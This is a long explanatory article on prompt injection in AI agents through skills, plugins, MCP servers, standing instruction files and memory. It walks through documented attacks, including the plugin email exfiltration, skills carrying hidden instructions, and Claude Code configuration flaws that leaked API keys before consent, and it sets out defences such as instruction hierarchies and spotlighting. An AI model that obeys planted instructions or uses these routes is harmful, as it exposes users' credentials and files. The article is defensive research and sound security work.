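# Untrusted skills, plugins and memory in AI agents: defences against prompt injection

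## How agents load skills, plugins and memory

An AI agent is a language model together with a program called the agent runtime, or "harness". The model only produces text. The runtime sends the model its input, reads the output and carries out the actions specified there, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. People use agents to write software, handle correspondence and do research. Much of the text that steers an agent through a job, such as instruction files, tool descriptions, web pages and documents, comes from strangers. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker who gets a sentence into any of this material can try to take over the agent's work.

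### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which outputs either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls. Codex resends the whole conversation on every query, including tool outputs, so a sentence added early is usually still in the model's input much later.

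All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. When a conversation grows too long, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

The runtime tracks the source of each piece of the prompt. Codex gives each item a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight its content should have. But the model receives a single stream of tokens, and training alone determines how reliably it gives each role that weight. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside a language model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token to predict.

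Developers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form field, and a poorly written program pastes it into a query, which the database then runs. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should instead design systems to limit the damage.

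### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discusses an example by Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain such tricks, but GPT-3 still printed the joke.

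Willison at first hoped for something like a parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and was still open to injection through the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the model designs of the time.

In a direct injection, the person typing into the application writes the planted instruction, as in the translation example. In an indirect injection, a third party puts it into content that the application fetches later, and the user may never see it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and described how it can arrive through web pages returned by a search, incoming emails and code in public repositories. They found that text invisible to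 a human visitor could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open in the Edge browser. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it.

Indirect injection matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent reads much that its user never looks at and can act on what it reads. Extensions have increased both what agents can read and what they can do.

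### From typed calls to free text

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers in March 2023. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a developer supplied a manifest, which is a short file describing the plugin, and a specification of the operations that the developer's server would accept. Users chose their plugins when they started a conversation. ChatGPT then placed documentation for those plugins in the model's context, and the model composed calls to them. ("Plugin" has since become a loose word for any installable extension that adds tools, skills, settings or connections to an agent.)

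These plugins gave access to live information and outside services. Their protections were fairly strong, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as the reference point for judging everything that came later. A plugin could offer only the operations it had declared, with typed parameters, so a date field took a date. Its code ran on the provider's server, never on the user's machine. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it, using automated and human checks.

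None of this controlled what the model read. In *Applying a Systematic Evaluation to OpenAIs ChatGPT Plugins*, Iqbal warned against trusting plugins implicitly, since third parties write them. OpenAI's own red-teamers, testers who attack a product before release, had found that plugins without safeguards could perform sophisticated prompt injection. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a working attack, which Willison reported in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*. ChatGPT fetched a web page through one plugin, text on the page led the model to retrieve the user's latest emails through another, and a further web request sent the data out. Each of those calls could pass a type check, which tests the shape of a request but not where the instruction to make it came from.

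Users could not start new plugin conversations after 19 March 2024, and existing ones ended on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Li and colleagues attribute the low uptake to the programming that plugins required and to the format's inability to express procedures with many steps.

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), every AI application needed its own connector to every data source, so ten applications and twenty sources could require two hundred connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* announced an open standard to replace them. A developer can expose a database or a calendar by writing an MCP server, and any application that implements the protocol can connect to it.

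In the July 2026 version of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a schema that defines its parameters and their types. A weather tool, for example, might take one parameter, the location, as a text string. The model reads the description as free text, and a tool's result can also be free text, so both can carry an injection. The specification requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional statements about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

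Unlike ChatGPT's plugin system, MCP has no mandatory review, and Li and colleagues observe that users typically install servers straight from source repositories. A server may also run on the user's own computer with the user's access rights, whereas ChatGPT plugins always ran elsewhere.

Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. The format also dropped the typed interface. A skill is a folder with a file of plain-language instructions, and sometimes scripts and reference files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing one to preparing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Someone who cannot program can write down how a firm prepares its quarterly figures, and an agent can follow the instructions. This ease of writing probably explains much of the format's spread. Li and colleagues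 count several dozen agent products that have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

The drawback of the skill format is that it no longer defines what a skill may do. A skill's text can direct the agent to take any action available to it, and its scripts run wherever the agent runs. The risk depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, a skill on the company's developer API runs in a sealed container without network access, while a skill in Claude Code, its coding agent, has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Li and colleagues graded the three mechanisms on four properties set by the formats themselves, such as whether instructions and data are separate. They rated ChatGPT plugins as protected on all four and skills as exposed on all four. The grades are the researchers' own judgement, but it is hard to dispute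 that skills are more exposed than plugins.

The formats don't require review, but at least one distributor does. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a directory for ChatGPT and Codex that accepts packages of MCP connections, skills or both, and reviews them before publication. After publication, the directory picks up changes to a plugin's MCP server automatically.

### What enters the context, and when

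Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a structured header, called the frontmatter, which must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Optional fields include a list of pre-approved tools, which some runtimes apply and others ignore. The Markdown body follows the frontmatter and has no format restrictions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files.

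An agent with fifty skills could not keep all that text in its context window, so runtimes load skills in three stages. Anthropic's documentation illustrates them with a skill for handling PDF files:

1. At startup, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the block of standing text at the head of the model's input. This costs about 100 tokens per skill.
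2. A user asks for the text of a PDF. The model matches the request to the skill's description and issues a command to read SKILL.md. The whole body, ideally under 5,000 tokens, now enters the context.
3. The body mentions a separate guide to filling in forms. This task involves no form, so the model leaves the guide unread. Had the body called for a script, the model could have run it.

The model itself decides whether a skill is relevant by reading a description that the skill's author wrote, so the author can influence when the skill activates. The description is also in the system prompt of every session, even if no one ever uses the skill, which makes it a good place for an attacker to put instructions. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) planted instructions in a skill for Claude Code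 and found that it made no difference whether they used the description or the body.

In the second stage, the skill body reaches the model through a file-reading command, much as a downloaded document or log file would. The model is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill body, whereas a cautious designer would want it to take information from those other files without following any instructions in them.

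By contrast, a script's source code need not enter the context at all. The model runs the script and receives its output, perhaps only the words "Validation passed". Anthropic presents this as efficient, and it is, since running a sorting program takes far less computation than having a model sort a list token by token. But it also means that the model can act on a result without seeing what else the script did to the user's files or sent over the network. The model can open the script first, and Anthropic advises authors to make clear whether a script is there to be run or read, but during a normal task the model may see only what the script prints.

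### Standing instructions and memory

Many agents also load a standing instruction file at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and a number of other agents use AGENTS.md. The file typically holds a project's conventions, such as which commands run the tests, how to format code and which folders to leave alone. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* shows the contents of AGENTS.md above the user's message in Codex's prompt. Unlike a skill body, a standing instruction file loads without being activated, so anyone who can edit it can add instructions to every later session in that project.

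Persistent memory is any other text the runtime saves to a file or database for use in later sessions. The runtime retrieves some of this text and adds it to the prompt, where it becomes part of the same stream as everything else. The model's weights do not change. Researchers often classify memory using terms from psychology. Semantic memory holds facts, such as a user's dietary restrictions or a client's name. Episodic memory holds past experiences, such as what the agent tried in an earlier session and the result. Procedural memory holds ways of doing things. It overlaps with skills, since Anthropic recommends asking Claude to save its successful approaches and common mistakes as a skill. Runtimes may also summarise or merge old notes into shorter entries.

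Greshake and colleagues noted as early as 2023 that a model could copy an injection into its memory, allowing it to persist across sessions. Memory poisoning is the usual name for getting an agent to store false or malicious content that affects later sessions, by whatever route the content gets there.

### Counting attacks

Studies of these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the stated effect. This rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as an attempt and as a success. For blatantly harmful instructions, *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of malicious instructions in skill files, reports one rate over all individual runs and another that counts an injection as successful if it works at least once in five runs. The skill, the position of the planted line and the user's task vary between those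 five runs. If each run had an independent 20% chance of success, the first rate would be 20% and the second 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The first rate describes the risk in a single use, and the second is closer to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

What counts as a successful attack can also depend on an organisation's policy. Some instructions in the benchmark, such as one to back up each edited file to an outside server, are harmful in some organisations but routine in others. Schmotz and colleagues therefore tested them with a policy that forbade the action, with one that permitted it, and with no policy. An agent that uploads the files has clearly failed on security under the first policy but behaved correctly under the second.

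Test results for a defence depend on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive, meaning that someone designed or tuned them with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a developer blocks every document that contains a well-known injection phrase. The attack success rate falls to zero on a test set built from that phrase, but an attacker who knows about the filter can reword the phrase, and David C points out that the possible rewordings are endless. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

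## Configuration, behavioural instructions and data

An agent's setup files contain two kinds of text. The runtime applies some of it directly and passes the rest to the model, which may or may not follow it. Whether a safety rule holds depends heavily on which kind it is, but the two look much alike, so it is often hard to tell from the file.

### Three kinds of input

Configuration consists of settings that the runtime applies regardless of what the model decides. For example, if a settings file forbids a command and the model requests it, ordinary program code checks the request against the rule and refuses it, even if the model is confused or under an attacker's influence.

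A behavioural instruction is text for the model to follow, such as the sentence "never delete files" in a standing instruction file. The runtime puts the sentence into the prompt. Whether the model follows it depends on the model's training, the rest of the context and, to some degree, chance. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but no program enforces them.

Data is text that the model should use as information but not follow as instructions, such as a log file, a web page or a customer's email. It is untrusted input when its author has no authority over the agent. Program code separates configuration from everything else, but behavioural instructions and data reach the model as tokens in one stream, so only the designer's intention and the model's training separate them.

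Parameterised database queries enforce that separation in code, because the database works out the structure of a command before it fills in any values. If a visitor types a database command into a name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and does not run the command.

To summarise an email, by contrast, a model has to process the email with the same machinery as the request for a summary. Developers who build prompts from templates can get part of the database's protection by encoding the values they insert. If an email contains the markup that opens a system message, encoding turns that markup into literal characters, so the email can't be mistaken for a separate message with higher priority. Encoding protects the prompt's structure, but it leaves ordinary sentences unchanged, including any that ask the model to do something.

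### Settings and CLAUDE.md in Claude Code

Anthropic documents the split in detail for Claude Code. Users and administrators write permission rules in settings files, and each rule allows a tool call, denies it or makes the runtime ask the user. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context. In its permissions documentation, Anthropic describes the rules as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", and adds that text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md changes what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

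CLAUDE.md contains behavioural instructions, which Anthropic calls "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic advises keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows long files less reliably, and making each instruction concrete enough to verify. For an action that must never happen, it recommends a hook, a command that the runtime runs at a fixed moment. A hook that runs just before each tool call can block the call.

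Claude Code handles conflicts between settings differently from conflicts between instructions. It ranks settings in five levels, from highest to lowest: an organisation's managed settings, options the user types when starting the program, the user's personal settings for the project, the project's shared settings and the user's general settings. If two levels give different values for an ordinary setting, the higher one applies, with a few documented exceptions for security settings. Claude Code doesn't rank CLAUDE.md files this way, but joins them together and gives the model all of them. If two instructions contradict each other, no program resolves the conflict and Claude may pick one arbitrarily, so a user can't look up which one it will follow.

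Even a settings file can contain text that the runtime doesn't enforce. An administrator can put CLAUDE.md text in the managed settings file, under a key reserved for it. The runtime loads that text before users' own instructions, but the model is no more bound by it than by any other CLAUDE.md text. If a company put its ban on uploading source code there, the ban would be in its most authoritative file but would still depend on the model complying.

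Configuration rules can miss cases their author meant to cover, because the runtime applies them as written. Claude Code's rules for shell commands, for example, match the text of the command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push with an option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For limits that have to hold, it recommends sandboxing, which restricts what a running program can reach.

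A setting can also leave a decision to a model. Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges unsafe. The choice of mode is configuration, and explicit deny and ask rules still apply. But each verdict is a model's judgement, so it is a mistake to rely on it as one would on a deny rule.

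When Claude Code fetches a web page, a separate model call usually reads it, and Claude receives that call's answer instead of the raw text. This probably removes a good deal of planted text, but the answer is still derived from an untrusted page.

The table below applies the distinction to Claude Code, using Anthropic's documentation. Several of the entries come from a single SKILL.md file.

| Text | What acts on it | What happens |
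|---|---|---|
| Deny rule in a settings file | Runtime | The runtime blocks calls that match the rule as written |
| CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | Model | The model usually complies |
| A skill's allowed-tools field | Runtime | The listed tools run without a prompt until the user's next message |
| A skill's model and effort fields | Runtime | The runtime switches model or effort level while the skill is active |
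| A skill's description and when_to_use fields | Runtime, then model | The runtime lists up to 1,536 characters of them, and the model decides whether the skill fits the task |
| Specially marked commands in a skill's body | Runtime | The runtime runs them before the model sees the skill |
| The rest of the skill's body | Model | The model usually complies |
| A skill's license and compatibility fields | Neither | Claude Code accepts the fields and does nothing with them |
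| An email or log file | Model | The model should treat it as information, and no program ensures this |

### What the specifications and other products require

The two open specifications leave most of this to the runtime. For instance, MCP's rule about untrusted tool annotations works only in applications that implement it. Li and colleagues point out that MCP does keep part of a boundary, because the model fills in defined parameters for a defined operation.

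The Agent Skills specification goes less far. Li and colleagues observe that it doesn't require a skill to declare the capabilities it needs, and doesn't enforce what a skill does declare. Without a binding list of requirements, a user who runs a skill in a sandbox can't check whether the sandbox is tight enough by comparing what it permits with what the skill needs. Li and colleagues regard this as the main difference between skills and the earlier formats, more important than any single weakness.

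The specification permits six frontmatter fields. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents more than a dozen others that work in Claude Code, but uploading a skill with one of those extra fields to Anthropic's claude.ai fails with an error. According to *Frontmatter Compatibility*, an unofficial guide, other products may silently ignore unfamiliar fields, and OpenAI's Codex keeps its additional skill settings in a separate file instead of in the SKILL.md header.

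Silently ignoring an unsupported field is a problem when the field is a safeguard. One Claude Code field stops the model from starting a skill on its own initiative, which is useful for a skill that deploys software to customers. If Claude tries anyway, the runtime blocks the call. If a colleague copies the skill folder to a product that doesn't support the field, the line will still be at the top of the file but may have no effect.

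Products also differ in what they block until the user trusts a folder. Snowflake, a data-platform company, describes broad restrictions in its CoCo Desktop agent. Until the user trusts a workspace, the agent can't access its files, and the workspace's hooks, MCP servers, project skills and AGENTS.md instructions stay disabled. The restrictions cover behavioural instructions as well as configuration, which makes sense because a stranger may have written either. However, adding a workspace to the product's Agent Manager automatically marks it as trusted.

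### Skill fields that are hard to classify

In Claude Code, a skill's "allowed-tools" field pre-approves tools, although its name suggests a limit on what the skill can use. The listed tools run without a permission prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, so a skill's author can bypass some of the permission prompts that protect the user from that skill. Every other tool remains callable under the usual rules, unless it is removed with a separate field, "disallowed-tools". The pre-approval expires when the user sends another message, but the skill's instructions stay in the context for the rest of the session. For skills that come with a project, Claude Code applies "allowed-tools" only after the user has trusted the folder, and Anthropic advises reviewing these skills first because their configuration can grant them broad access.

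This field's effect has also varied by product and date. In May 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on Claude Code's runtime, stated that the field "does not apply when using Skills through the SDK". By November, Anthropic was telling developers that they could use the field to pre-approve tools in SDK sessions for project and personal skills, unless their organisation accepts only centrally managed permission rules. A developer who concluded in spring that this line in a downloaded skill was harmless would need to check again.

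Something similar seems to have happened in Claude Code itself. Earlier researchers had found that it still asked before running a pre-approved tool. When Evans (2026, *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*) tested frontmatter for the security company HiddenLayer, Claude Code ran such a tool without asking.

A skill's author treats the description field as metadata that tells people what the skill is for, but the description also stays in the model's prompt. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* therefore lists malicious descriptions separately from malicious skill bodies.

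A related field, when_to_use, adds a third complication, because Claude Code appends its text to the description the model sees but leaves it out of the menu the user sees. When Evans moved an instruction from the description to this field, it disappeared from the menu, but the model still followed it. Two popular skill directories, skills.sh and ClawHub (the registry for the OpenClaw agent), also hid the field unless a visitor opened the raw file. This part of the problem looks easy to fix, because a menu or web page can display everything the model will read.

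The model and effort fields affect security as well as cost. Evans ran one web-page summary with a small model at low effort for $0.0274 and with a larger model at high effort for $0.1451, about five times as much. In Evans's tests, Claude sometimes recognised planted instructions, refused them and warned the user, but the refusals stopped after Evans changed the frontmatter to select a less capable model at low effort. Evans doesn't report the number of runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The mechanism is plausible because a model's own judgement is one of the few defences against a bad behavioural instruction, and whoever writes the instruction can also choose a less capable model to read it. Administrators can limit this with a list of permitted models, and Claude Code will not switch to a model that the list excludes.

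The body of a skill can also contain commands for the runtime. Claude Code lets skill authors mark commands that the runtime executes before the model reads the skill, replacing each command with its output. A skill for reviewing recent changes can use this to include a list of those changes. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) examined how this affects the model's ability to refuse. The researchers took a skill in circulation that sent the user's GitHub credentials to an outside server, and redirected it to a server of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the theft and refused. The researchers then moved the theft into commands that the runtime executes in advance. The model again refused to execute the skill, but the runtime had already sent the credentials.

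Administrators can disable these commands for most skills. Even then, relying on the model to detect an attack would be unwise, because in Datadog's later tests Opus 4.7 ran the skill without identifying the theft. Datadog presents this as an observation about its own set-up, not a general property of the model.

Enforcement can also block one route and leave another open. A developer using the Agent SDK can list the skills that the model may invoke. The runtime hides all other skills from the model and rejects attempts to invoke them, but their files remain on disk, where the model can open them with its ordinary file tools. To keep the text of those skills from the model, the developer would also need a rule restricting access to the files.

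### Configuration from a stranger's repository

Configuration reliably takes effect, whoever wrote it. Claude Code's shared project settings are a file in the repository, the folder of code that a team works on together, so everyone who copies the repository gets the same permissions and hooks. Anyone who can commit changes to the repository can edit that file, which takes precedence over the user's own general settings. If a hostile author edits it, the runtime applies the changes just as reliably, because it can't judge whether to refuse them.

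Claude Code relies mainly on folder trust. When someone starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted before, Claude Code shows a dialog to confirm that they want to proceed. Allow rules in the repository's settings don't apply until the user accepts. MCP servers defined by the project have a separate approval prompt. Claude Code also prompts the user if a project's CLAUDE.md imports text from outside the working directory.

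Claude Code ignores some settings when they come from a repository, even a trusted one. A project's settings can't start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts, although they could before version 2.1.257. They also can't determine whether Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or both.

Claude Code handles the allow rules in personal project settings according to where the settings file probably came from. The file is local and normally stays out of the shared repository, so Claude Code applies its allow rules without waiting for folder trust, on the assumption that the user wrote them. If the version-control system is tracking the file, someone else may have supplied it, and the rules take effect only once the folder is trusted.

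A project skill can replace one of Claude Code's bundled skills by having the same name, but it can't replace a personal skill, because the user's skills outrank the project's. The order is reversed for settings, so an administrator could easily get it wrong.

Folder trust has two practical gaps. First, the trust dialog appears only in interactive sessions. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's security documentation, trust verification was off when Claude Code ran non-interactively, as in automated jobs. Second, a single acceptance can allow a lot. The security company Adversa AI reports that after a user accepts one trust prompt, a repository's configuration can start a server program in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

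### What repositories could do before consent

Between July and October 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point reported three ways a repository's settings could harm someone who opened it in Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe all three in *Caught in the Hook* and report that Anthropic fixed them before publication.

The first concerned what users had agreed to. A repository could define a hook that ran when a session started. The trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected another prompt before the hook ran. But when they accepted the dialog, their test command, which opened a calculator, ran immediately. Anthropic responded with a more explicit warning.

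The second defect, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-59536, bypassed consent altogether. A repository can define MCP servers, and starting a server means running a command on the user's computer. Claude Code had a warning for this, but the repository's settings could approve the servers in advance. When Donenfeld and Vanunu used a repository that did both, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog, before anyone could answer it. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) rates the defect's severity 8.7 out of 10 (high) and gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

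The third, CVE-2026-21852, leaked credentials. A repository's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code made several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each carried the user's API key, the secret that identifies the account to be billed. Opening the repository was enough to send the key to an attacker. Keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave an attacker full read and write access to files that colleagues had uploaded. Version 2.0.65 fixed the defect, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026).

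MITRE's record lists this vulnerability as 5.3, or medium, under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists 7.5, or high, from a rating in the older format. The two ratings are based on different judgements of the loss of confidentiality, which is marked high in the older format and low in the newer one. The higher rating seems more accurate for someone whose key opens a team's shared files.

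In each of these attacks, the runtime read a settings file and did what the file specified, too early or without a clear enough warning, so the attacker did not need to deceive a model.

### Why a patch works here and not for prompt injection

Anthropic fixed the two catalogued defects by changing the order of events. MCP servers now require approval regardless of the repository's settings, and Claude Code makes no network requests until the user has accepted the dialog. Both fixes implement the requirement that nothing in a repository may cause a command or a network request before the user consents. Programmers can meet this requirement by reordering code, and testers can check it by watching which programs start and what traffic leaves the machine, which is roughly how Donenfeld and Vanunu found the problems. After the fix, an attacker gains nothing by rewording the settings file.

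GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records another such mistake, from November 2025. On computers with the Yarn package manager installed, Claude Code could run code from a project's Yarn configuration just by checking Yarn's version number, again before the trust dialog. Anthropic patched that too. Similar mistakes will probably turn up elsewhere. There may be many places where a runtime uses untrusted files too early, but developers can work through them.

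It is much harder to write a comparable requirement for instructions and data. The rule "The model must not follow instructions that it finds in data" would prevent an agent from installing a program by following the steps in its README file, even when the user asked it to. A stranger wrote those steps, but following them is the task. The agent should still stop if one of the steps sends the user's passwords to an outside server. The harmful step and a legitimate one may have identical grammar. They differ in whether they serve the user's purpose, and no program can look up that purpose with certainty.

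Even if a runtime could correctly label every sentence as instruction or data, the labels would have the same limits as the roles that Codex attaches to each part of a prompt. Skills can't be labelled this way at all, because the body of a downloaded skill contains instructions that a stranger wrote and the user has asked the agent to follow. Li and colleagues conclude that incremental measures alone can't fix the missing boundary between instructions and data, the unenforced capability declarations or the one-time approval.

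Training can still lower the rate at which models follow planted text, and a runtime can restrict what a deceived model can do. But a lower rate is a different kind of assurance from a patch. Version 2.0.65 closes the route by which repositories leaked keys before consent, however an attacker words the file, whereas nobody can list the attacks that still work on a better-trained model.

The patches protect users only until they accept the consent dialog. After that, hooks and approved servers run as designed, even if a hostile author wrote them. Protection then depends on whether the user checked the configuration before accepting, but Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that developers tend to treat such files as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

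## Ranking and marking inputs by trust

Programs can't reliably separate instructions from information in the web pages, documents and other text that skills and plugins return, so developers have tried to get the model to do it. OpenAI trained models to rank inputs by role. Microsoft researchers altered external text so that a model could recognise it. Other groups trained models on prompts with one field for instructions and another for data. All three methods lower the attack success rate in at least some tests, but researchers disagree about how much protection remains once an attacker adapts to them.

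### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) traced prompt injection to a lack of privilege levels. Models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties, like an operating system that runs every program with full access to the machine. The researchers proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

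A lower-ranked instruction can still be legitimate. Wallace and colleagues call it aligned if it fits the goals of the higher-ranked instructions, and misaligned if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. Suppose a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars. A customer's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, so the model should comply, but a request that it become a gardening assistant is misaligned. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction if possible, and refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

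The researchers generated separate training examples for each case:

1. For aligned instructions, they had a model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

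To train a model to resist indirect injection, the researchers took existing examples of it browsing the web. A second model, trained to confuse the first, inserted instructions into the search results. The researchers then trained the browsing model to give the same answer it had given before the instructions were added.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved on every main evaluation, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on types of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, without the training, worked much less well.

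The training risked making the model reject everything ranked below the system message. On most tests with harmless requests, it complied almost as often as the comparison model, but it fell further behind on two sets that the researchers had designed to resemble attacks.

GPT-3.5 and these figures are long obsolete, but one simplification in the training still matters. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That works when an agent is looking up a basketball score, but not when the user asks it to follow a README or a skill. An agent that uses skills needs an exception to the rule, and the SKILL-INJECT benchmark tests how attackers can exploit that exception.

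Ranking by role also makes the runtime's labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on privilege escalation in agent runtimes, argues that correct labelling is a security requirement because models learn to give privileged text more influence. If a runtime labels an attacker's text as a system message, this training makes the model more likely to obey it. The paper adds that ordinary training data reinforces the tendency, since models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system prompt.

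Four ranks may also be too few. An agent might have to weigh a company policy, a user's request, a project's standing instruction file, a downloaded skill and a web page that the skill fetched. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy, with larger training penalties for breaking rules near the top. According to the paper, no earlier published training method had gone beyond three or four levels or accounted for the severity of a violation.

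### Marking external text

Few organisations can retrain a leading model, but anyone who writes prompts can use spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, introduced it at Microsoft. The application alters external text in a recognisable way before the model reads it. The system prompt describes the alteration and tells the model to take no instructions from text that carries it. There are three versions:

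- Delimiting places special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so that "the meeting is at noon" becomes "the^meeting^is^at^noon".
- Encoding converts the whole document into another form, such as base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A capable model can still read it.

Delimiters mark only the edges of a document, while datamarking and encoding mark all of its text. Hines and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack succeeded more than half the time, and a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0% with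 datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding reduced it sharply for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, but not for GPT-4. The researchers therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They also noted that datamarking may not work for some inputs, such as code, which makes up much of what a coding agent reads.

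The test was easy because every attack was a variation on the same simple instruction, and the researchers had not tuned the attacks to defeat spotlighting. They advised against using delimiters, partly because an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert their own. Datamarking partly protects against this kind of forgery, because an application can choose a marking character that never appears in ordinary text and delete it from incoming documents. But even a perfect mark only identifies where the text came from, and the model may still follow instructions in it.

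### Separate fields for instructions and data

Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed StruQ, short for "structured queries", in 2024 to give language models something like a parameterised database query. An ordinary program puts the user's instruction in a prompt field and the external text in a data field, separates them with reserved tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the external text. The developers fine-tune the model on examples that have instructions planted in the data field and correct answers that respond only to the real instruction. Wallace and colleagues point out that this is stricter than their hierarchy, since it trains the model to ignore every instruction in the data, including harmless ones.

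Meta SecAlign, an open model from 2025, uses the same separation but is trained differently. Each training example pairs a good answer, which does what the user asked, with a bad one, which does what the planted text asked. Training makes the model more likely to give the good answer and less likely to give the bad one. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and messaging.

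An attacker can't forge the boundary between these fields, but the model, unlike a database, has only a learned tendency to ignore commands in one of them. Only testing can show how strong that tendency is.

### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents cover instructions in tool results. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default. The model should treat instructions in this content as information unless someone with authority has delegated that authority to the content. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding what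 to do for the user.

Both rules are more flexible than the 2024 training. For example, a user who asks the model to follow a README gives the README some authority. The model then has to judge how far that authority extends, a question the user may never have considered.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the Model Spec through a large and varied set of examples. OpenAI also trains the model to identify and resist injection attempts.

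### Attacks designed for the defence

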